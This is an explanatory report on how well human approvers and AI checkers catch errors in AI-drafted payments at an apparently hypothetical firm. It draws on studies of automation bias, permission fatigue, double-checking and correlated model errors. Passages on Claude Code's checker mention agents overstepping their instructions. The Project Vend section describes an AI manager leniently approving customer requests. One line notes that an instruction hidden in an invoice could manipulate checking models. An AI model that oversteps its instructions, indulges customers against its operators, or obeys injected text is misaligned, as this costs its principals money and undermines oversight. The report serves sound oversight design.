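Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

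Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Payment review is easier in one respect, because a count of 190 shelves isn't ambiguous the way a mammogram is. The result probably applies better to questions of judgment, such as whether a repair bill is an expense or an improvement to the building.

People also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that the label sometimes mattered when education experts revised deliberately wrong scores on student work. If the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 percent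 further from the objective rating when the score carried an AI label, but if it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

Studies of accountants and financial managers point in both directions:

- Auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted good AI-based advice, according to two experiments that Gies College of Business (2026) describes.
- Managers at companies that use AI accepted a figure nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's recommendation when the audit evidence came from an AI system rather than a person, the Wisconsin School of Business reports.
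- Auditors' impressions of how sophisticated a tool was could bias their judgment, but not when a supervisor had warned them that they were paying too little attention to signs of error. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* attributes the bias to a halo effect.

None of these studies gives a detection rate for payments. They suggest that an approver's attitude to AI could raise her false alarms as easily as her misses, and that a supervisor's expectations matter.

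Relying on the AI often makes sense. In a pilot experiment by Choi and Xie, participants with AI help categorised accounts faster and more accurately, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Average accuracy can rise even while people miss most of the AI's mistakes, as long as the AI makes few.

A better AI system may even make its reviewers less accurate. ICAEW's *AI and ethics* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs, some of them with algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. Suppose an update halves the error rate of Larkfield's AI system from 2 to 1 percent, and the approver relaxes so that her detection rate falls from 70 to 50 percent. About 11 wrong payments a month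 got past her before the update, and nine do afterwards. If she had stayed as careful as before, only about five would, so the company gets a third of the possible improvement.

### When errors are rare

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search simulated baggage scans for a target. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The error rate assumed for Larkfield is also 1 percent.

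The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in daily work and 12 percent in the session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security staff and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

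People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing here" and begin to answer too soon, or because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

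An approver knows which fields to compare, and the software can highlight a quantity that doesn't match the goods receipt. Her task is therefore different from searching a picture for a hidden shape, and we can't use the fourfold increase to estimate her miss rate. But boredom and hasty answers are just as possible when reviewing payments. Highlighting also leaves her to find the errors that the software missed, which are rare and unmarked.

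### The fiftieth request of the day

The largest recent body of evidence on how people respond to repeated requests from an AI agent comes from Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, up from the 93 percent it reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

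The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding task, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These figures are very poor, but there are good reasons not to apply them directly to accounts staff. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Each request also interrupted another task, whereas reviewing payments is the approver's job. Some of the decline may come from people who click quickly throughout and so reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic ran the study and used it to support replacing manual approval with its automated checker. But the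 testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

The table applies several detection rates to Larkfield's single tier, using the same assumptions as before about errors, losses and the cost of a review.

| Detection rate | Wrong proposals stopped a month | Wrong proposals released a month | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 16.2 | 1.8 | $1,110 |
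| 70 percent | 12.6 | 5.4 | $1,430 |
| 35 percent | 6.3 | 11.7 | $2,860 |
| 13.6 percent | 2.4 | 15.6 | $7,350 |

If Larkfield's approver were as inattentive as the testers, reviewing a $5,000 payment would cost more than it saved. Lowering the threshold in response to a bad month could backfire, because each extra proposal adds to the workload that made her inattentive.

The automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, which suggests that software should do as much checking as it can before a person looks. But an earlier version of the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic conceded that switching to the checker was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

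Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some of them had surely just changed their minds about what they wanted. Still, a plan gives the reader something to judge, which is another reason to show an approver related invoices together.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684, and created an order for $444 billion.

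The trader did check the order. One field normally displayed the order's total value, but its price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields on the same screen had the correct total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms.

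A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and the window had one button to override all of them and another to cancel everything. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and contained no figure because the market data was missing.

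The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. One last window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Received by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

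The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave that morning, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The trader noticed the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

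This case is useful to anyone who designs an approval screen, even though no AI system drafted the order and the trader was checking their own work rather than a colleague's. The trader looked at a single summary figure, which matched what they expected. There were too many warnings to read, and one click dismissed hundreds of them. Larkfield should put the few most serious warnings first and require a separate answer to each.

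Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added a $4 billion block 11 days after the error. Larkfield could likewise set its software to block any payment larger than the purchase order allows, even if the reviewer approves it. The handover that morning also shows that deputies need to know which alerts matter, as well as have permission to act on them.

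### Planting errors in the queue

Larkfield can measure how many errors its approvers catch by planting some. Suppose the software adds two false proposals a day to the queue, or 40 a month, and the payment system blocks them even if the approver accepts them. One might have a changed bank account, another a quantity that exceeds the goods receipt, and a third a repeated fee, as in the Bank-World returns case. If the approver stops 28 of the 40, her measured detection rate is 70 percent.

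With 40 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 percent, so one month's result is a poor basis for judging an individual. Combining several months or several approvers gives a better estimate. The extra reviews take 200 minutes a month and cost about $200.

Anthropic's experiment worked this way, and it was safe because the researchers changed only the text on the screen. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a registered plan from a team at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, describes a trial with a similar method, in which human-resources and finance professionals look for errors that the researchers have seeded in documents. If the planted errors are cruder than the AI system's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high.

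The evidence that planted errors solve this problem is less convincing. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people immediately learned whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

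Forty planted errors would raise the share of wrong proposals in Larkfield's single tier from 1 percent to just over 3 percent, so errors would still be rare. Ten minutes of practice at the start of the day, with many wrong proposals and immediate feedback, would be closer to the method that worked. Larkfield should count false alarms before and after to see whether the practice is worthwhile.

### Limiting the pace

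Larkfield's 90 daily proposals in the single tier take seven and a half hours to review at five minutes each. If one approver clears them in two hours, she spends 80 seconds on each, and Larkfield should find out which checks she is leaving out. A cap of 12 reviews an hour would at least reveal the shortage of time. If nobody can review carefully for more than six hours a day, one person can handle only 72 proposals, so Larkfield needs a second approver to share the queue.

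The cap may not improve her attention, though. Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, and an approver can wait for a timer to run out without reading anything. Anthropic's results suggest limiting the number of reviews in one sitting instead, perhaps to 30 before a change of task. The company did not test whether a break restores attention, but Larkfield could find out by comparing the share of planted errors caught early and late in a session.

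### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have the approver reach her own answer first, so that she can't approve a figure simply because it looks plausible. For the shelves, the software would show her the order, the goods receipt and the invoice, and she would enter the amount due before seeing the AI system's figure. If she entered $8,740 and the AI system had proposed $9,200, the software would hold the payment until someone explained the difference.

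*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this kind of exercise reduced over-reliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants who work with AI, is more cautious about whether the benefit carries over to accounting. It warns that compulsory checking can become a formality, or make people stick to a mistaken first judgment. An approver who overlooked the credit note and entered $9,200 might defend that figure against a correct proposal. It would be sensible to send such disagreements to someone else.

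The extra work should also save more than it costs. Suppose that entering her own answer takes the reviewer three more minutes, at a cost of $3, and raises the detection rate from 70 to 80 percent. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong and each undetected error loses half the payment, the added saving averages 0.05 percent of the payment, which exceeds $3 only for payments above $6,000. Larkfield could require an independent figure for the larger payments in the single tier and for questions of judgment, where reviewers are likely to rely most on the AI's answer.

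### What approval costs the people waiting for it

Human review can be the largest cost of running an AI agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. In that estimate, human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs, and the AI model's processing for 20 to 25 percent. The figures are for customer service rather than transaction approval, and MongoDB sells technology to companies that build such agents.

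Approvers have to be paid, and they also make other people wait. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, that covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices and needed a separate government office to approve their spending. The researchers let a randomly chosen group spend more cash without prior approval and gave the approving office a fixed list of the documents it could demand from them.

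Giving officers autonomy lowered the prices they paid by 9 percent without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where approvers had tended to hold purchases back until the end of the financial year, so approval meant to protect public money had been making purchases there more expensive.

That doesn't mean Larkfield should give its AI system more autonomy. The officers in Punjab chose suppliers and negotiated prices, so autonomy let them find better deals. Larkfield's AI system drafts payments after a buyer has agreed the price. The approvers in Punjab could also delay a purchase for months, while Larkfield's approver normally decides the same day.

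The experiment is better evidence about slow approval. At Larkfield's assumed rates, a review saves an average of 0.35 percent of the payment, before counting the approver's time. If suppliers came to expect late payment and raised their prices by half a percent, the delay would cost more than the review saved. Larkfield should therefore track how long its approvers take as well as how many errors they catch.

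## Dual approval: when a second reviewer adds protection

Larkfield sends about 200 payments a month, each above $50,000, to two approvers. The second approver is meant to prevent theft by the first and to catch honest mistakes the first missed. These aims call for different arrangements, because a thief needs the second approver's help or inattention, while an honest mistake gets through whenever both approvers overlook it.

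### Stopping a dishonest approver

Suppose an approver and a friend set up a fake consulting firm and send Larkfield an invoice for $60,000. Consulting produces no goods receipt to check the invoice against. When clerks prepared payments, at least one other employee would have read the invoice before it reached the approver. Now the AI system drafts the payment, and under single approval she could be the only employee who reads the invoice. Requiring a second approver restores review by another person.

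The second approver has to be free to refuse. An employee who reports to the first approver may not want to question the payment. Larkfield's software should also reject a second approval from anyone who has already approved the payment, including a deputy covering for both approvers. Banks offer similar dual controls on outgoing payments, and when a company has declined them, courts have sometimes left it to bear the loss from a theft.

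Two approvers can also collude to steal. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora compared individuals with pairs in a laboratory bribery experiment and found that requiring joint decisions increased corruption. The pairs' messages suggest this happened because arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. The result suggests that two people who share the gains and can discuss the decision may be a poor check on each other. It doesn't show that dual approval encourages theft in a finance department, because a laboratory game can't reproduce the threat of dismissal or prison.

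Larkfield can make collusion harder by having its software pick the second approver at random after the first has decided. If four colleagues are eligible and one is an accomplice, a dishonest approver has a one in four chance of being paired with the accomplice. Otherwise, her fake invoice goes to an honest colleague, who still has to read it to catch the fraud.

### How many errors get past two people

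Honest mistakes are easier to quantify. Suppose the first approver catches 70 percent of the wrong proposals she examines, as assumed earlier, and misses 30 percent. If the second approver also misses 30 percent, and their misses are independent, 9 percent of errors get past both.

That multiplication is valid only if the two approvers miss errors independently. The first approver stops most of the obvious errors, so mainly the hard ones reach the second. Both approvers may also rely on the same misleading document or misunderstand a contract in the same way. Dependence is the degree to which a second reviewer tends to miss what the first one missed.

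Engineers who study nuclear power plants have a standard way to allow for this. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook, has five levels of dependence between one human failure and the next. Each level has an equation for the chance of a second failure after a first. N is the chance that the second person would fail if the two were independent, and it is 0.30 in the table.

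| Dependence | Equation | Second approver misses | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30 percent | 9 percent |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 33.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 40 percent | 12 percent |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 65 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Complete | 1 | 100 percent | 30 percent |

The equation for high dependence puts the second approver's miss rate halfway between 30 percent, her rate if the two approvers were independent, and certain failure, so she misses 65 percent of the wrong proposals that reach her. Out of 100 wrong proposals, 30 get past the first approver and 19.5 get past both. The second approver stops 10.5, half as many as she would if the two were independent.

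The equations are less exact than they look. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its levels and recommended that later researchers revise them. Even so, engineers have used the original values for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to measure dependence by having student operators start up a simulated nuclear plant. On a scale where zero means the two actions are independent and 100 percent means the second is certain to fail if the first does, high dependence is 50 percent. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the experiment didn't test one person checking another. These results are a reason to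 treat 65 percent as a working assumption that Larkfield should replace with its own figure.

Larkfield can get that figure by planting errors in the queue, as it does for single approval. Suppose both approvers review the same 40 planted errors and each misses 12. If their misses were independent, the second approver would miss about four of the first one's 12. If she misses eight of them, or 67 percent, the dependence is close to the level THERP calls high. With only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 86 percent, so the company would need to combine results over a year or more.

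### The amount at which a second review pays

The formula for a first review needs two changes. The second approver can stop only the errors that the first one missed, and dependence reduces the share of those that she catches:

**Break-even amount = cost of second review ÷ (error probability × first approver's miss rate × unrecovered share × share the second approver stops)**

If the second approver is a senior manager who spends ten minutes on each payment at $120 an hour, her review costs $20, compared with $5 for a routine one. Suppose 1 percent of payments are wrong, the first approver misses 30 percent of those errors, and half of the money is not recovered. With high dependence between the approvers, the manager catches 35 percent of the errors the first one missed. Her review then breaks even at a payment of $20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.35), or about $38,000.

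| Assumption changed | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $38,100 |
| The two approvers are independent | $19,000 |
| The second review costs $5 | $9,500 |
| The first approver misses only 10 percent | $114,300 |
| 0.2 percent of proposals are wrong | $190,500 |
| 5 percent of proposals are wrong | $7,600 |

Larkfield's $50,000 threshold is above the calculated amount, but lowering it would change little, because a second review of a $45,000 payment saves $23.63 on average and costs $20. Improving the first review would matter more. If the first approver missed only 10 percent of errors, a second review would be worth its cost only for payments above $114,300.

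Each month, about two of the 200 payments in Larkfield's dual tier are wrong. On average, the first approver stops 1.4 of them and the second stops 0.21 of the remaining 0.6, or about one error every five months. The second reviews cost $4,000 a month, so Larkfield spends about $19,000 for each error the second approver catches.

She may do worse than that, because only about three in every thousand payments that reach her are wrong, and a manager who has found no errors for five months has little reason to expect one today.

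The formula doesn't count deterrence, which may be the better reason for some second reviews, such as requiring two people to approve any payment to changed bank details. If 5 percent of these payments are fraudulent, as assumed earlier, and nothing is recovered, the second review would break even at about $3,800. It may still be worthwhile for smaller payments, because a fraudulent account that gets through once can receive every later payment to that supplier, and the rule may discourage an employee from entering her own account.

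### What happened when hospitals added a second checker

Hospitals provide the most useful comparison, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The task resembles payment review because a nurse compares the drug, dose and patient with a written order, and most orders are right.

There is limited evidence that having a second nurse check medication helps. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. One of those three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

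In the largest trial in that review, nurses at a geriatric unit gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. There were 2.98 errors per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about one error per 1,160 doses. This estimate is shaky, as Koyama and colleagues explain, because the trial relied on voluntary incident reports for some kinds of error.

A smaller experiment in the same review suggests that the type of error matters. Researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. In the single-check group, 54 percent caught the wrong drug, as did everyone in the double-check group. Only 9 percent of the single-check group and 33 percent of the double-check group caught the wrong dose. The groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, most of the double-check group missed the wrong dose, an error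 much like paying the right supplier the wrong amount.

A 1998 study of medication dispensing found better results for double-checking. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that an independent check in the study detected 95 percent of errors and cut the error rate from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors, agrees that good studies are lacking but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously.

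### Two signatures without two reviews

One explanation for the weak results is that the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses double-checked only 36 of them (1 percent) independently. Another 92.5 percent received what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

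For example, if a nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains five milligrams, the colleague expects to see five. The equivalent at Larkfield is a message that reads "Shelving invoice, all fine, just needs your approval".

Where policy required double checks, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between doses that nurses double-checked and doses they didn't. Where checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do one. Nurses may have known when they needed help, or those who asked for a second check may have been more careful already. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

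The checks were also expensive, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

Making the second check independent may not be enough to reduce medication errors in hospitals. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines a US hospital unit that stopped requiring independent double checks. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the data covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines over 40 months, and doses with independent double checks had no lower rate of errors or other medication events than those with single checks.

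A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested the question more directly. In two-hour simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, with each pair using both systems in random order. They caught 66.3 percent of the errors with single checks and 77.7 percent with independent double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

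The averages don't show the large difference between experienced nurses and those with less than five years in the job. The table shows the share of errors that nurses missed, along with the shares predicted from the single-check figures under independence and under THERP's high dependence.

| Nurses | Single check missed | Double check missed | Prediction if independent | Prediction with high dependence |
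|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7 percent | 22.3 percent | 11.4 percent | 22.5 percent |
| Experienced | 36.8 percent | 17.5 percent | 13.5 percent | 25.2 percent |
| Early-career | 27.0 percent | 33.0 percent | 7.3 percent | 17.1 percent |

The high-dependence equation almost exactly matches the result for all nurses combined, but this is partly luck. Experienced nurses did better than it predicts. Early-career nurses missed slightly more errors in pairs than alone, although that difference could easily be chance. THERP's worst case, complete dependence, assumes that the second person catches nothing the first missed, so it cannot represent a pair that does worse than one person alone.

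The trial suggests that adding a second person could do harm by making the first less careful. Early-career nurses detected 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort on a shared task.

The same thing could cancel the benefit of dual approval at Larkfield. With high dependence, the second approver misses 65 percent of the errors that reach her. If the first approver relaxes because a colleague will look later, and her miss rate rises from 30 to 46 percent, then 30 percent of errors (46 × 0.65) get past both approvers, the same share that one careful approver would miss alone.

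Low staffing has a similar effect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available second nurse made nurses less likely to follow the rule. They recommend reserving double checks for riskier situations and giving staff the time and tools to do them properly. This is a good argument for keeping Larkfield's dual tier small, because staff have time to give ten payments a day two proper reviews each, but probably not 90.

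### Three people approve the Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, the cosmetics maker. It sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

Citibank's staff wanted to pay out only the interest on Revlon's loan, but the bank's loan software couldn't easily do that. They had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account. This meant changing three settings, named "principal", "front" and "fund", according to the judge who heard the later lawsuit, but the employee who prepared the payment changed only "principal".

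Two more people had to approve the transaction. Both looked at it and believed that changing the "principal" setting was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but everyone expected that, because the interest was supposed to leave.

All three approvers missed this error because they shared the same false belief about the software, and a fourth with the same training would probably have approved the transaction too. By contrast, if three people each missed 30 percent of errors independently, fewer than 3 percent would get past all of them.

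Citibank might have avoided the mistake if its reviewers had asked instead how much cash would leave the bank. Someone who calculated the interest separately and compared it with the total outgoing payment would have seen the difference without understanding the three settings. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years and an appeal to win its case.

### The $81 trillion credit

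In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. Staff had used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the person entering the payment had to delete. That person missed the zeros, and so did a second employee who checked the transaction.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

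The third employee may have been more alert than the other two, but also had better evidence. The mistake appeared on the payment screen as a long row of zeros in a field that always had them, but in the account balances as a sum larger than most countries' economies. Another review of the payment screen might well have failed too.

People prepared the payments in both cases, but an AI proposer adds another way for two approvers to make the same mistake. If Larkfield's approvers read the same AI-written summary, an error in it can mislead both. A screen that shows the wrong transaction can also mislead both. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed. Larkfield should therefore give its approvers different evidence where possible. One might start from the purchase order and the goods receipt,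 while the other starts from the supplier's account history and the amount of cash about to leave the bank.

### One after the other, or at the same time

Under sequential approval, the second approver receives a payment only after the first has approved it. She doesn't have to review payments that the first approver rejects, and the first approver can give her useful information, such as a failed attempt to phone the supplier. But the sequence also primes her to approve, because she knows that a colleague has already found the payment acceptable and may know that the colleague is usually right.

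Under parallel approval, both reviewers receive the payment at the same time, and neither can see the other's decision until both have recorded one. Both must approve the payment for it to be released, so either can block it. Parallel approval can also be faster, since the payment waits only for the slower reviewer.

If the first approver rejects 1.4 wrong payments and four correct ones a month, parallel approval gives the second approver only five or six more payments to review, at a cost of about $108. Larkfield gets a second decision that the first can't influence, and a record of where the two approvers disagree.

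Parallel approval doesn't keep two approvers' decisions independent if they talk before deciding. An unsure approver will naturally ask the colleague at the next desk, and usually she should. Larkfield can let the two discuss a payment after both have recorded a decision, then keep the original decisions in the log along with the final one.

If the two approvers disagree, the software should hold the payment until someone resolves the dispute. If the approver who rejected it can change her answer after a call from the one who approved it, the more senior or more impatient person will tend to win. The software can instead request the document that settles the question, or send the payment to a third reviewer.

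Both arrangements create more false alarms than single approval. If each approver wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct payments and their mistakes are unrelated, two approvers will hold up almost eight correct payments a month, compared with four under single approval. These are large payments, so the delays may upset important suppliers.

### The same checks twice, or half each

The approvers can both check everything, or they can divide the work. For example, one might verify the payee's identity and bank account while the other checks that Larkfield ordered the goods, received them and agreed to the price.

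Dividing the work means that only one person looks for any particular error. If each approver still misses 30 percent of the errors in her half, the result is no better than single approval. But each approver has fewer things to check in the same time and knows that nobody else will check them, so she may miss fewer of the errors. Two identical checks with high dependence let through 19.5 percent of errors, so dividing the work catches more honest errors if it lowers each approver's miss rate below that.

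A second reviewer is also useful when the checks need different knowledge. A warehouse manager can tell whether Larkfield needs a $70,000 conveyor belt, but may not know how to recognise a forged bank letter.

Dividing the checks between two reviewers can fail if one of them is dishonest. Suppose the person who verifies payees replaces a genuine supplier's account number with her own. The person checking the purpose sees nothing wrong because the order, the goods and the price are all correct. The payment has two signatures and appears to have dual approval, but one person controlled the only check that could have exposed the theft.

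Larkfield's two approvers can divide most of the work, but both should compare the bank account with the supplier's record, because that is the part a thief would need to control. Neither approver should be the person who confirmed a change to that record. One can then check the order and delivery while the other looks for earlier payments and related invoices. At least one should also review the combined effect of the transaction, to catch errors like the double fee in Bank-World.

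### Could the second approver be another AI?

A second AI model is an attractive substitute for the second person because it costs very little, is available when staff are away, and can check hundreds of payments without tiring. Whether it can replace that person depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the AI system that drafted the payment and from the person who approved it.

Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even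 across developers. Buying the second model from another company therefore helps less than one might expect.

The 60 percent figure isn't a miss rate for payment review. A checking model that works out its own answer can expose an error even when that answer is also wrong, as long as it differs from the first. On Bank-World's credit-facility task, for example, a person would have looked into a disagreement between $19,000 and $24,200, but not into two matching proposals of $19,000.

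Bank-World offers a rough example closer to Larkfield's business. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the model that made the double-fee error least often, made it in five of eight attempts. If Opus had redone the task to check another model's work, it might have repeated the mistake about 62.5 percent of the time. That is close to the 65 percent THERP's equation gives for Larkfield's second approver, although eight attempts at one task can't establish a general rate.

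An AI that approves requests rather than recalculating them faces another difficulty. Anthropic tried this kind of review in 2025 in Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. Claudius had been giving customers too many discounts, so Anthropic added an AI manager called Seymour Cash to supervise it.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of items given away fell by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic concluded that the manager had not been much help.

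Some of the requests may have been reasonable, so an approval rate of about 89 percent doesn't prove carelessness. The trial also involved only one small shop, and Anthropic changed other things at the same time. Still, the manager and the shopkeeper were both Claude models, and the manager seems to have shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please customers. Larkfield would take a similar risk if it asked a second copy of its payment model whether a supplier's request for early payment seemed fair.

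A second model can still be useful. COSO favours cross-checking between models and notes that AI allows some validation that would otherwise be impractical at scale. It lists cross-checking alongside human review, performance testing, continuous monitoring and outside validation.

The numbers support COSO's case, especially for small payments that no person would otherwise read. Suppose a second model costs ten cents per proposal and catches 35 percent of the errors. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of correct proposals in the 8,000-item batch tier, people will do about 158 extra reviews each month at a cost of $792, or about another ten cents per proposal. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong and half the money paid in error is never recovered, the 20-cent check pays for itself on any payment above about $114.

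For payments above $50,000, Larkfield can run the same check before the two people decide, and show them any disagreement between the models only after they have recorded their own views. The company should also add a calculation done by ordinary software, which COSO accepts as a benchmark. A rule that compared the cash leaving the bank with the interest due would have stopped the Revlon payment, regardless of what the three approvers believed about the settings.

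A second model protects against theft less well than a second person. A model can't be bribed, but an administrator who controls both models can change both, and an instruction hidden in an invoice may manipulate both. COSO advises organisations to separate AI assistance from authoritative decisions in areas of significant impact. At Larkfield, that means a large payment still needs two people who can refuse it, regardless of how many models have marked it as correct.

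## Batch approval: what a random sample can and cannot show

Larkfield sends its smallest payments, 8,000 a month, in daily batches of about 400. A person reads only a random sample of each batch before the money leaves. Most of the wrong payments are outside the sample, so she never sees them. But the sample lets Larkfield estimate how often the AI system gets small payments wrong, and gives it a reason to stop a batch when that rate jumps.

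### One batch, from close to release

At two o'clock, Larkfield's software closes the day's batch of 400 payments. After that, neither an employee nor the AI system can add a payment or change an amount, and later proposals wait for the next day. Otherwise, the reviewer might sample from a list that differs from the payments actually sent.

The software then moves the exceptions to individual review. Today there are 16, which leaves 384 payments. The exceptions have to come out before the sample is drawn because they are more likely to be wrong than the rest, and the sample is supposed to represent the payments that Larkfield will release without further review.

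Next, the software draws 60 of the 384 at random. Neither the people who prepare payments nor the AI system should be able to predict the draw. If Larkfield checked every sixth payment, a dishonest employee who learned the pattern could place a false invoice where it wouldn't be checked. Larkfield therefore uses a random number generator that the AI system can't access, and runs it only after the batch has closed. It also stores the generator's starting number so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

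The reviewer checks each of the 60 sampled payments against its source documents, as she would under single approval. If a document is missing, she can't swap that payment for an easier one, because missing documents are one of the problems she is looking for.

Larkfield releases the rest of the batch, extends the sample or holds everything, depending on how many wrong payments she finds. She removes the wrong payments in every case. At five minutes each, the 60 reviews take five hours and cost $300 a day.

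### The chance of finding a wrong payment

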